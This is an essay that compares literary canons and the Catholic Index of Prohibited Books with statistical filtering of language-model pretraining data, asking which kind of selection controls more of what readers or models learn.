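Guillory (1993), in *Cultural Capital*, argues that selection happens in schools, long before anyone judges a book. Schools control who learns to read and write well, and people who never learned to write left nothing to judge. In this way schools distribute what the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called "cultural capital", the knowledge and ways of speaking that bring social advantage. By the same reasoning, adding a working-class novelist to a university syllabus does little for working-class people who never get to university.

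Guillory also thinks the canon as a whole is imaginary. Teachers deliberately choose the works on each syllabus, but nobody chooses the complete tradition that people imagine behind them. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2013) quotes his claim that schools project "an imaginary cultural unity" that never matched the culture of the nation.

Barbara Herrnstein Smith puts more weight on feedback. In an extract from *Contingencies of Value* (1988), she argues that a text survives through continuous interaction between the text, changing conditions and the ways a culture passes things on, not because institutions conspire to preserve it or because each generation recognises its timeless virtues. If teachers assign a novel, for example, publishers have a reason to keep it in print, which makes it easier for other teachers to assign. Students who learn from that novel what a good novel is will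 then judge others by it.

A toy model shows how strong such feedback can be. Suppose two equally good novels have one reader each, and every new reader picks a novel with a probability equal to its share of the readers so far. The shares eventually settle, and every split is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that, without anyone planning it, one novel ends up with at least 80% of the readers.

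Smith's account can be criticized as circular. The University of Alberta's *Herrnstein Smith & Fish vs. Dasenbrock*, a set of critical reading notes, raises the question of what could ground value if people always impose it from outside. The notes also give Shelley's *Prometheus Unbound* as a possible counterexample to her claim that a work wouldn't survive if it radically undercut establishment ideology. The first objection seems answerable, since feedback can amplify a small initial advantage of any kind, including merit. But this doesn't show how much of a classic's reputation comes from the initial advantage and how much from the amplification.

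Harold Bloom, a critic at Yale, argued in *The Western Canon* (1994) that works enter the canon through aesthetic strength, which includes originality, command of figurative language and intellectual power. He thought the most important judges were later writers, who have to struggle with the influence of the strongest earlier ones, above all Shakespeare. He regarded attempts to choose works for their social usefulness as an attack on literature.

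It is hard to recognise aesthetic strength without relying on a taste that canonical works have formed. Altieri (1983), in *An Idea and Ideal of a Literary Canon*, sets out a version of this objection, that even attempts to escape history are products of history. Bloom's account does explain, as feedback alone doesn't, why writers in very different societies have kept returning to a few of the same predecessors. But those writers mostly had similar schooling, so this is weak evidence against Guillory.

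### Readers as selectors

Franco Moretti argues that ordinary readers select the canon. His essay "The Slaughterhouse of Literature" (2000), reprinted in *Distant Reading*, begins with the 1845 catalogue of a small lending library in Derby. The library wanted only successful books, yet only a couple of the roughly 40 titles on the catalogue's first page are still familiar. Moretti estimates that even a generous canon of 200 nineteenth-century British novels would be about 0.5% of those published. That implies a total of 40,000, though he also mentions 20,000, which would make the share 1%.

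Moretti argues that readers keep a book alive by buying it, which gives publishers a reason to reprint it for the next generation, and that professors mostly approve the result afterwards. Universities took about a century to accept Arthur Conan Doyle, whom readers liked immediately. Moretti's best evidence is a table of the novelists with the most British editions between 1750 and 1769. Laurence Sterne ranks first, Henry Fielding second and Daniel Defoe fifth, although nobody taught a course on the novel until long afterwards.

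Moretti says the canonical novelists "are all there", but he names only nine of the top 19. The other ten presumably include some whom few people read today. Selling well may have been almost necessary for survival, but it wasn't enough. Moretti accepts that steady sales over generations matter more than early popularity. He also points out that some supposed late discoveries had never disappeared, such as *Moby-Dick*, which went through at least 13 editions between 1851 and 1900.

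Moretti explains how a few books come to dominate by borrowing an economic model of film audiences, similar to the toy model above. The model doesn't explain why the first viewers prefer one film to another. Moretti attributes such early preferences to literary form, and he tested this idea by looking for clues in detective stories. In about 20 stories from Conan Doyle's time, he found that several of Conan Doyle's rivals used no clues, and those writers are now forgotten.

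However, half of the stories in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* never show the reader the clues, and at most four of the 12 have clues that a reader could decode. Moretti then read 108 mystery stories from the *Strand*, the magazine that published Holmes. Stories without clues became, if anything, more common during the 1890s. He suggests that rival writers were still looking for something better, or were too set in their ways to change. Either is possible, but the results give little support to the idea that clues determined which stories lasted.

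Moretti also accepted an objection from a student, Jessica Brent, who argued that anyone who searches forgotten books only for a device that made a canonical author famous will find inferior versions of that author and miss what else those books were good at.

### How deliberate is it?

None of these accounts describes a group choosing the canon together. In Guillory's account, teachers choose on purpose, but each chooses only a small part of the canon. In Moretti's, readers choose for pleasure, without meaning to preserve anything. Smith rejects the idea of a conspiracy, and Bloom thinks great works impose themselves on writers who might prefer to escape them.

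The sharpest conflict is between Moretti and Guillory. Moretti accepts Guillory's description of the academic canon but thinks that canon has little to do with what most people read. He thinks the emphasis on poetry misled Guillory, because professors could do as they liked with poems that few other people were reading. In *El fin del comienzo*, a later reply to a critic, Moretti acknowledges that publishers, distributors and advertisers also affect what succeeds. He still considers readers the most powerful selectors, because real hits in the cinema gain momentum from word of mouth after the initial publicity fades.

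For novels, Moretti has the better evidence about how books became famous. Readers alone may not keep them famous, since many people now first read Austen because a teacher told them to. Moretti himself expects that if readers stop enjoying Austen, a dozen English professors will be able to replace *Persuasion* with *Adeline Mowbray*, but hardly anyone else will care by then.

### How much does a canon control?

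A teacher can make a syllabus match an aim quite closely, but the people who select a canon don't share an aim for it to match. If Guillory is right, even a school system that tries to give a nation a common culture mostly produces the appearance of one.

A canon excludes almost all works, but only in the sense that most people ignore them. By Moretti's figures, doubling the canon of nineteenth-century novels would reduce the unread share only from 99.5% to 99%. He therefore doubts that arguments over which few authors to add can change anyone's picture of literature as a whole.

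The market and the universities agree on some authors and disagree on others. Both chose Conan Doyle, but the universities did so a century after the market. In the twentieth century, American and British critics promoted the metaphysical poets, such as John Donne. This was an important change inside universities but, according to Moretti, changed nothing outside them.

People can see a syllabus and argue about it. Stanford University's required course on Western culture set off a national dispute in the 1980s, and the faculty voted to replace it in 1988. But people can argue about some choices and overlook others. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2015) describes an unstated assumption behind the Stanford debate that any work worth studying would be a printed book.

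A choice is even harder to contest when the selectors don't admit to making one. In an article in Critical Inquiry (1983), Smith noted that literary scholars in the 1940s and 1950s argued about whether criticism should evaluate works, but didn't question the traditional academic canon in those debates. By discouraging open evaluation, these scholars protected the evaluations that earlier critics had made. In a market, there may be nobody to argue with, because thousands of people who each prefer one detective story to another have made no decision that an author could appeal against.

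Readers can usually go outside the canon by using libraries and second-hand shops, asking friends or reading current bestsellers, so a teacher's control over a student's reading may end with the course. These alternatives help less if the reader never learned to read difficult prose, which is Guillory's point about schools, or if a book has gone so long without a reprint that hardly any copies remain.

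### The Index of Prohibited Books

The Roman Catholic Church's *Index Librorum Prohibitorum*, or Index of Prohibited Books, was a far more deliberate attempt to control reading. Other authorities also published such lists. According to the University of Notre Dame, the University of Paris published the first formal index in 1544, and lists from Louvain, Portugal, Venice and Spain followed within seven years.

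Pope Paul IV had the Roman Inquisition, the Church's court for heresy, prepare Rome's first Index of Forbidden Books, which appeared in 1559. Printers, booksellers and scholars protested because it was so strict. A revised version followed in 1564, after the Council of Trent, a meeting of Church leaders that set out the Catholic response to Protestantism. Catholic World Report's *When the Church condemned books* records that in 1571 a separate committee of cardinals, the Congregation of the Index, took charge of the list.

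Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) explain in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* that the Index had three parts. One named heretical authors and condemned everything they had written or would write. Another listed particular works by authors who still belonged to the Church, and the last dealt with anonymous works. From 1564, the Index also included ten general rules. According to EBSCO's *Index Librorum Prohibitorum*, the first nine described kinds of work that were automatically forbidden.

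Condemning whole authors made the list easier to use, but it also banned a lot of harmless writing. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, report that more than half of the roughly 1,000 writings condemned by the 1559 Index contained no passage against religion. They count 2,118 authors across all the Catholic indexes issued before 1600, about 65% of whom had all their works banned. Some lists included Aristotle and Cicero, typically because a Protestant had written a preface to an edition of their work.

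The censors chose books less systematically than the rules suggest. The New York Review of Books describes an understaffed office that might examine a book because someone had translated it or because an offended reader in Paris or Lima had sent it in. In 1575, one official wished "that for many years nothing be printed" so that he could catch up.

### Disagreements among the censors

Before the Vatican fully opened the relevant archives in 1998, historians had to rely on partial records. Later work shows that the censors often disagreed. *The Curses of Modernity* (Tarrant, 2025) compares three leading Italian historians, Adriano Prosperi, Vittorio Frajese and Gigliola Fragnito. According to Frajese, the Inquisition took a harder line on Bibles in everyday languages and on the Talmud than either the bishops or the Congregation of the Index did. In the early 1590s, the Inquisition delayed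 a revised Index until the Congregation dealt with its objections.

Fragnito adds that the conflict was partly about jurisdiction, since bishops wanted to keep deciding who could read a translated Bible. Reading Religion's *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands* mentions a papal representative in Brussels who favoured the 1564 edition of the Index over later ones because it left more decisions to local clergy.

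Even censors could have their own works placed on the Index. Jacques-Hyacinthe Serry, a professor in Padua, was a member of the Congregation of the Index, yet several of his works were banned. Blasutto and de la Croix also found ten censored authors among 173 published scholars at the Jesuits' university in Rome, although the Jesuits helped lead the Church's campaign against Protestantism.

### Corrections and permissions

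The censors could ban a book *donec corrigatur*, meaning "until corrected". The Congregation listed the changes it required, and an edition with those changes could then circulate. This let the Church keep a useful book while removing the passages it objected to.

Marino (2023) describes a late case in *Sane ed innocue edizioni*. In March 1825, the Congregation placed Carlo Botta's history of Italy from 1789 to 1814 on the Index until corrected, because some passages were disrespectful of the Church. A devout Catholic publisher had the text corrected on his own initiative, then wrote to Rome to ask whether the Congregation would assess the new version. His letter seems to date from the early 1860s, more than 35 years after the ban. An author or publisher could find out what the censors objected to in a book and try to fix it, but only on the censors' terms and sometimes very slowly.

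The Church also licensed some people to read forbidden books, so the Index restricted their access to these books without ending it. *Beyond Sarpi* uses applications for this permission to study what Italians read about the Council of Trent. Paolo Sarpi's hostile history of the council was banned, but applicants also asked for many other banned works on the subject, including legal commentaries.

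### Enforcement and evasion

The penalties for reading or keeping a forbidden book included excommunication and confiscation of property. In Venice, officials inspected the customs house, bookshops and storerooms, burned the banned books they found and fined the owners. Enforcement could change quickly with politics. According to Comino, Galasso and Graziano's *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, Venetian printers faced hardly any censorship until 1547, when a shift in the European balance of power brought the city closer to the pope.

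Punishment also varied widely. The Church had the philosopher Giordano Bruno burned at the stake in 1600. The poet John Barclay, whose satire of the Jesuits put him on the Index in 1608, later moved to Rome at the pope's invitation and went on publishing.

The Index had much less force outside Italy. Bavaria, Portugal and what is now Belgium adopted the 1564 rules, but France and most of Germany did not. Spain had its own lists. When theologians in Paris restricted the city's printers, some of the trade moved to Lyon and other places where the theologians couldn't enforce their rules. Librarians in Oxford used the Index to guide which Protestant books they bought. Rye argues in *Index Librorum Prohibitorum* that bans made people look for ideas that might otherwise have been forgotten.

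### Did the Index work?

Book bans controlled printing to a considerable extent. Becker and colleagues compared the number of editions of banned and other authors before and after a ban. After the Paris index of 1544, editions of banned authors in the surrounding market fell by more than two-thirds relative to those of other authors. In the Catholic cities of the Holy Roman Empire, listed authors' share of all editions peaked around 1550 and then dropped sharply. Their share fell more slowly in Protestant cities.

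Becker and colleagues also estimate that 13.5% of the roughly 710,000 known editions printed in Europe up to 1650 were by authors on at least one Catholic index. The figure is only a rough guide to how much the censors tried to exclude, because it includes permitted works by listed authors and editions printed before the ban, but misses banned works by unknown authors. Many of the editions came from Protestant presses, so plenty of people could still read them.

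A smaller share of Italian scholars were censored, but they were an unusual group. Blasutto and de la Croix collected data on published members of Italian universities and academies. They used modern library catalogues to count publications, including later editions.

| Period | Published scholars | Share censored | Median publications, all scholars | Median publications, censored scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
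| 1400–69 | 210 | 7% | 72 | about 2,280 |
| 1470–1539 | 401 | 11% | 93 | about 1,180 |
| 1540–1609 | 773 | 8% | 73 | about 880 |
| 1610–79 | 778 | 7% | 40 | about 240 |
| 1680–1749 | 782 | 5% | 27 | about 170 |

The censored scholars had far more publications than the others, though the gap narrowed. Fame may explain part of the gap, since famous authors attract both censors and later editors, and a ban can make an author more famous. Still, judging by these figures, a list covering fewer than one scholar in ten could affect a large part of what people wanted to read.

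Blasutto and de la Croix also estimate what would have happened without censorship, using a model in which authors learn from earlier books and printers choose between safe and risky ones. They conclude that the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher, which isn't the same as 43% more publications. About half the effect comes from talented people moving to safer work. Michelangelo Ricci, for instance, gave up mathematics for Church law, though his reasons aren't certain. The 43% depends on the model's assumptions, so the decline in output is better established than the share of it that censorship caused.

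Historians disagree about how much authors came to share the censors' aims. The poet Torquato Tasso voluntarily submitted his work for inspection. Prosperi takes this as a sign that writers had absorbed the Church's rules, while Frajese thinks that many simply wanted to be sure they were orthodox. Fragnito replies that members of literary academies were often reluctant to do what the censors asked. If Prosperi is right, counting banned books misses much of the Church's control, because the most obedient authors avoided writing anything the censors would ban.

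The losses were probably greatest for people with little education. A scholar could apply for a licence or obtain a Latin book from abroad, but ordinary Italians depended on books in their own language. Fragnito found that schools had used chivalric romances and religious poems to teach reading, and that catechisms and prayers gradually replaced them. She believes this slowed the spread of literacy.

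### Why it ended

The Church depended on governments to enforce its bans, and Frajese describes how Italian states gradually took over censorship for their own purposes. Publishing also kept growing, so a complete list became even less realistic than it had been in 1575. The Church abolished the separate Congregation of the Index in 1917 and published the last edition of the Index in 1948.

The Second Vatican Council tried to open the Church to the modern world. As it ended in 1965, Pope Paul VI reorganised the office responsible for doctrine. The following year, the office announced that the Index no longer had the force of Church law. Catholics still had a moral duty to avoid books that endangered their faith, but they had to use their own consciences to decide which books those were.

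## Is statistical filtering more or less controlling than editorial selection?

The Index was a determined attempt to control what people read, and it only partly worked. Developers of web filters, by contrast, mostly want less junk and better benchmark scores, but their filters determine much of what a model can learn from the web.

Control here means how far a selector's choices determine what a reader or a model comes to know and value. One way to judge it is to imagine changing only the selection. If a teacher swaps one novel for another and the students end up with much the same outlook, the teacher had little control over that outlook. A filter has a lot of control over what a model knows about health if removing medical pages leaves the model unable to answer health questions.

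This definition doesn't require the selector to get what they wanted. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel still determines where the car goes. So we need to measure both how much the result depends on the selection (control as effect) and how closely the result matches the selector's aim (control as intention).

### Five points of comparison

| | Filter on a pretraining corpus | Canon or syllabus | Index of Prohibited Books |
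|---|---|---|---|
| **Match between aim and outcome** | Poor for harm, disputed for quality, good for some technical subjects | Close for a syllabus; a canon has no single aim | Partial: printing of banned authors fell, but the lists also covered much harmless writing |
| **Amount excluded** | Often around 90% of the text | Over 99% of works, mostly through neglect | About 2,100 authors before 1600, many of them popular |
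| **Agreement among selectors** | Often low on individual pages, though developers share rules and data | Partial: readers and universities agree on some authors | Frequent disputes, and different lists in different countries |
| **Visibility and means of appeal** | Some developers publish their rules, but authors get no notice | Anyone can read a syllabus and argue with it | Published lists; authors could correct some books on the censors' terms |
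| **Other sources open to the reader** | None during pretraining, some afterwards | Libraries, shops, friends | Licences and foreign presses |

The percentage of text excluded doesn't measure how much remains. By Moretti's figures, even a generous canon leaves out 99.5% of nineteenth-century British novels, while the classifier used to make FineWeb-Edu discards 91% of FineWeb. The text it keeps is equivalent to 13 million books of 100,000 tokens. A person who reads a book a week for 60 years finishes only about 3,100, so a model trained on FineWeb-Edu is exposed to a wider range of text than any professor of literature could read.

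The share of pages removed is a poor measure of control unless one also knows whether similar pages remain. A model would probably learn about photosynthesis almost as well if a filter removed nine in ten pages on the subject, but it could learn little African American Language (AAL) if a filter removed nearly all the pages written in that dialect.

### The case that filters control less

Filters miss a lot of the text they are meant to remove. The audits found that filters removed harmless pages and kept hateful ones. A censor this inaccurate would have trouble keeping any idea out of circulation. For example, a typical web corpus used to train a model contains the claim that vaccines cause autism, the rebuttal, and a court case about it.

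Harm filters also don't enforce a doctrine. They respond to vocabulary and to patterns in their training labels, so a page that argues for theocracy or for abolishing all taxes can pass easily if its wording is ordinary. People selecting by hand might give politics more weight. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the two students said they would keep 54 sentences because removing them would lose a political viewpoint, and remove 17 because the framing was politically slanted.

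This argument works much better for harm filters than for quality classifiers. Penedo and colleagues told Llama 3 to give higher scores to text that would be useful in primary and middle school. That instruction expresses a view of what text is for, even if it isn't a creed. The classifier then applied that view to 15 trillion tokens, which is more text than any ministry of education has applied a syllabus to.

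A filter's errors don't restore the reader's freedom, either. If a filter wrongly keeps a racist essay and wrongly removes a page about same-sex marriage, the two mistakes don't cancel out. Developers who use an inaccurate filter don't get the corpus they wanted, but the filter may still change the model.

### The case that they control more

A canon mostly works by drawing attention to some books, and readers can still find the others. A filter removes rejected pages from pretraining entirely, so the model can't learn from them directly then, although other pages may quote them.

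Nobody explains a classifier's exclusions to the people affected. The Congregation of the Index at least listed the changes it wanted in some books. A website's owner doesn't learn that a page scored 2.4 when it needed 3, and the score wouldn't identify a passage to change. Even a developer who wanted to explain the score could say little, because it comes from a regression on a few hundred numbers that represent the whole text.

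Developers also reuse one another's corpora, rules and labelled examples, so a single choice can affect many models. A model depends on its corpus for language itself, learning grammar from the same text as history. A child, by contrast, can already talk before opening a first schoolbook, usually in the dialect spoken at home, and still speaks that dialect if the books omit it.

The claims about reuse and about the lack of other sources carry most of the weight, and both need qualifying.

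### One filter, many models

Suppose five developers each wrongly discard 10% of harmless pages. If their mistakes are independent, one harmless page in 100,000 is missing from all five corpora. If they share a filter, one in ten is missing from all five. Each developer's error rate is the same in both cases, but the shared filter removes the same pages from every corpus.

Philosophers who write about automated hiring argue that this difference matters morally. An employer who rejects everyone whose surname begins with Q is being silly, but applicants have no general right to an employer who pursues its own interests sensibly, and they can apply elsewhere. If every employer buys software with the same quirk, the same people can't find work anywhere. A loss that serious needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't provide one. On this view, the main problem is that the exclusion is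 systematic, so making the rule less arbitrary wouldn't necessarily solve it.

The argument doesn't transfer neatly to web pages, because many authors don't want their text used for training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 25% of the thousand most visited websites bar GPTBot, the crawler that collects training text for OpenAI. The owners of those sites would presumably welcome exclusion from a training corpus.

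The harm more plausibly falls on users. Someone whose assistant misunderstands Nigerian Pidgin can switch to a competitor, but that won't help if the competitor's developer filtered its training data with the same word list. The misunderstanding matters more when someone asks a medical question than when they ask for a limerick.

The philosophers suggest choosing at random among several rules that work about equally well, so that nobody fails every time. GPT-3's filter was already partly random, which gave low-scoring pages some chance of being kept. For a corpus, though, randomness mainly spreads the losses more widely. How well a model learns a dialect depends on how much of it the model sees, and a dialect whose pages each have a 16% chance of being kept will still be scarce in every corpus.

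Sharing a filter might make selection worse overall, even if the filter is the most accurate one available. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that something similar can happen in hiring. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates using its own staff, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is slightly more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

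Two firms can both end up worse off by switching from staff to an algorithm. In a small example, they hire from three candidates worth 100, 50 and 0. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by 0.5 for the staff and by 0.46 for the algorithm. If both firms rely on their staff, each hires someone worth 62.1 on average. If only one switches to the algorithm, it gets 63.8, so each has a reason to switch. Once both have switched, each gets 61.8, less than when both relied on staff. Neither will switch back, because a firm that did so alone would get 61.4.

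The loss occurs because the firm that chooses second no longer gets an independent opinion. If the algorithm overrates someone, both firms use the same bad ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which the better algorithm causes this loss.

The damage in the example is small, less than half a per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which analyses a different hiring market, concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. More importantly, developers don't compete for pages the way firms compete for candidates. Any number of corpora can include the same page, so no developer has to accept a worse one because another developer took its first choice.

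The value of an independent opinion does carry over. A person who asks two assistants the same question learns more from the second if the two developers made different mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan also treat the harm to people whom every firm rejects as a separate problem, and that problem doesn't depend on competition.

### How alike are the filters?

There is good evidence that filters disagree. Two toxicity classifiers in the earlier audits agreed on only a quarter of the sentences that at least one of them flagged. DCLM's quality classifier seems to give higher scores to question-and-answer text, while FineWeb-Edu's gives higher scores to school material. A page that one developer discards therefore has a reasonable chance of passing another's filter.

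But filters that disagree about individual pages can still have similar biases. Most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested gave lower scores to text flagged as AAL. The guardrails audited by Stranisci and colleagues, which come from organisations on three continents, show a similar pattern. Llama Guard flagged 6.5% of sentences mentioning Western Europeans, compared with 26.2% for its comparison group, and the other two guardrails also flagged Western Europeans less than average. Even Alibaba's guardrail flagged sentences mentioning East Asians unusually often, at 82.7%.

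Those rates come from sentences that a filter had already flagged, and the unusual batch of Central American sentences may have inflated the comparison. Hatebase's word list showed the opposite pattern, flagging Western Europeans about twice as often as others. These results suggest that guardrails share a bias, but they are weaker evidence about filters.

Shared training data would explain some of the similarity between filters. A new filter trained on old labels, such as Jigsaw's, may add less variety than one would expect.

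Disagreement among filters protects a single page better than it protects a dialect, because the page needs to get past only one filter. A model can learn a dialect only if enough of its pages get through, and a bias the filters share against the dialect lowers the number that pass each filter.

### Does a model read nothing else?

During pretraining, a model learns only from the corpus. Developers then train it on instructions, preferences and worked problems, and many assistants can also search the web and read what users give them.

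*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere's research group, Cohere Labs, looks at what later training adds. The researchers used a language model to tag 5.6 million texts for cultural content, such as a question about a festival, a custom or an opinion on Brexit. For the later stages, they tagged only the prompts.

| Dataset | Purpose | Share with cultural content |
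|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Following instructions | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Learning preferences | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Following instructions (crowdsourced from many countries) | 68% |
| PRISM | Learning preferences (crowdsourced from many countries) | 50% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI | 24% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in the share of cultural content from one stage to the next, which they call a culture funnel, but the preference data has more cultural content than the instructions. The comparison with pretraining is also uneven, because a web page of several thousand tokens has far more room to mention a festival than a one-line prompt does. The three people who checked the tags often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language,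 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Subject matter accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap between Dolci and the pretraining data. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci sample and almost none of CulturaX. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own share of cultural prompts within each subject, the published counts imply that about 26% of it would be cultural. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from comparing web pages with prompts.

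Even with these discounts, a model seems unlikely to recover lost dialects or customs from the standard datasets for later training. They are much smaller than a pretraining corpus, and developers built them mostly for other purposes. Aya and PRISM show that developers can do better by asking people in many countries to write the text, but these datasets are small too.

The team also tried to strengthen cultural knowledge in small models with 3.35 billion parameters. Training a finished model further on only the cultural prompts raised its score on NormAd, a test of social norms, by just 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. Sahu and colleagues got better results by training a base model on the full dataset with tags for culture, place and subject. It scored 8 points higher on NormAd than the same model trained without tags and 6 points higher on a test of social bias,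 but 1 point lower on BLEnD, which tests everyday knowledge of different cultures.

These results may mean that labels help a model use what it has already learned but can't supply missing facts, though the evidence comes from one small model. In a blog post about its study *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Cohere says that text from the communities themselves would be the ideal solution, but that it is expensive to collect and gaps will remain.

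Web search can supply facts more easily, and it reaches some pages closed to training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites bar GPTBot, but only 6.5% bar the crawler that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks for them. A filtered model can use what a search finds, as the biology experiments in *Deep Ignorance* showed.

Search is less useful when a model lacks the background to choose good search terms. It also does little for fluency. A model trained on very little Nigerian Pidgin will probably misread a Pidgin page even if it finds one. Users can explain a custom or correct a mistake, but they may have to do so again in the next conversation unless the developer trains on what they wrote. The share of cultural prompts was twice as high in real conversations as in Dolci, so training on those conversations might restore some of what filtering removed.

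Synthetic text is the least promising source for this purpose, because the model that writes it also learned from a filtered corpus and can only rephrase what the filter kept, not recover the content of removed pages. Translation has a similar limit. Sahu and colleagues point out that translating a dataset into more languages, without adapting it, adds no cultural variety.

So the claim that a model has no other source is false for facts and mostly true for language varieties. The developer who chose a model's corpus usually also chooses its later training data and decides whether it can search the web, whereas the teacher who wrote a syllabus doesn't control a student's friends, family or public library.

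### Selection before the filter

A filter can select only from the text it is given, just as an editor can choose only from the manuscripts that arrive. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that internet text overrepresents dominant viewpoints, however much of it a developer collects. Bender told the University of Washington news service that "not everybody's on the internet" and that some people who are don't feel comfortable taking part.

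Filters can then make the imbalance worse. Bender and colleagues warn that removing pages with listed words can suppress online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people, along with text in which people reclaim slurs or describe themselves positively. Later audits support the warning, though they also found that much of what C4's list removed was pornography. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers put resources into choosing and documenting their data instead of taking in everything on the web, which would mean more deliberate selection by people who can be asked about it.

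Website owners now make their own selection by listing the crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt. The file is only a request, but researchers have found that the main AI companies' crawlers respect it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the crawler rules of 3,668 news outlets with ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55% barred OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Politically neutral outlets barred it more often (58%) than left-leaning (20%) or right-leaning (4%) ones.

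If developers respect these bans and do nothing to compensate, their news text will come increasingly from unreliable and partisan sites. This may already be happening in FineWeb, where text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% of tokens in an early 2020 release to 0.26% in a 2025 one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that the bans caused the fall. They also report that the share from partisan sites rose, but their figures for the increase are inconsistent. In one passage the combined share rises from 28% to 31%, while in another the separate left and right shares rise from a total of 38% to 47%.

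A corpus can lose accurate news and still look slightly more educational, so a quality classifier wouldn't reveal the loss. The share of FineWeb that scores 3 or more for educational value averaged 8.3% before 2022 and has been 9.7% since.

The bans let publishers withhold their own work from readers they dislike, which authors on the Index could never do. Publishers can also sell access. After licensing deals, *The Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other papers let in OpenAI's crawlers but block other companies' crawlers. The news a model is trained on can therefore depend on what its developer was willing to pay.

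### Human choices inside the corpus

Statistical filtering also involves a good deal of editorial selection. A reference set such as GPT-3's depends on Wikipedia's editors, who decide which subjects deserve an article, and on publishers, who decide which manuscripts become books. The classifier applies their preferences to billions of pages they never saw.

The classifier extends people's choices to new texts badly, though, as the low scores for prize-winning poetry suggest. Its training data does not include the reasons for those choices.

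Some corpus builders let people choose the sources directly. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) describes one such corpus, the 1.6 terabytes of multilingual text used to train BLOOM, a model built by an open research collaboration called BigScience. ROOTS involved community hackathons, but its builders also used filters, removing texts with a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones et al., 2024).

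Arnett and colleagues worked on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text in which human selection played an even larger part. The text comes mostly from books and periodicals, much of it from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so editors and publishers had already selected most of it once. An existing toxicity classifier performed poorly on this material. It tended to give high scores to passages with many capital letters, and was also triggered by words such as "fear" and "army". A word list would have performed poorly too, because in one set of old newspapers "bitch" always referred to a female animal.

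The team trained a new classifier on labels from Llama 3.1, after checking candidate models against only 15 passages that people had rated. Mildly toxic text stays in the corpus with a warning. The team plans to have a language model rewrite the worst passages and to include the new versions in the corpus. The Church similarly allowed a book back once someone had corrected it, but in this plan no author or publisher takes part.

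In *Lessons from Archives* (2019), Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru argue that machine learning could learn from archivists, who have debated for decades how to collect records of people's lives and have developed a literature on the problems. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* lists the issues on which they think archives offer lessons: consent, power, inclusivity, transparency, and ethics and privacy. Jo and Gebru want developers to intervene more in what they collect, and to treat gathering and documenting data as a field of its own. They also propose that institutions form consortia to share the costs and own data on more equal terms.

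An archive has advantages over a filter when something is missing, because its staff can look up why they accepted a collection and people can offer them another. But careful human selection doesn't guarantee freedom. Jo and Gebru note that states founded the earliest archives to govern the public. Their proposal would also be hard to apply to trillions of tokens, so archivists would probably choose the sources and leave the individual pages to software.

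### Intention and effect

If control means getting the result you intended, most filters control less than a syllabus does, and less than the Index did at its strictest. A teacher who wants a class to know *Persuasion* can assign it and set an exam. Developers who filter out hate speech still end up with some in the corpus, and when they filter for "quality" they get whatever the classifier learned to score highly. The exceptions are narrow filters for technical subjects, which kept models ignorant of much of medicine and weapons-related biology, largely as planned, something no censor has been able to do to a reader who already had the books.

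Judged by its effects, filtering can be more or less controlling than editorial selection, depending on what else the model can learn from. A filter has little control over a common fact, because thousands of other pages repeat it and a search will find it. It has much more control over a dialect or a small language, which a model can learn only from large amounts of text. The software that scored pages for educational value may affect how well a model understands speakers of AAL more than any school's reading list affects how they talk.

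In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, deleting harmful documents left a model's choices in moral dilemmas largely unchanged, while adding comments on those documents changed its choices. Schools seem to work similarly, since a teacher explains what to admire in the books on a syllabus. A pretraining corpus usually has no such guidance until the developer supplies it in later training. If filters have a large effect on models' knowledge and a small one on their values, they are nearly the reverse of a canon, whose defenders and critics both care mostly about its effect on values.

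Responsibility also differs between editorial selection and statistical filtering. A person who objects to the Index knows what the cardinals intended and can argue against it. Nobody intended to remove Nigerian Pidgin from FineWeb2, so there was no policy to oppose, and its speakers had no way of knowing that the pages were gone. Because the loss was unintended, it was also easy to correct once the developers noticed it.
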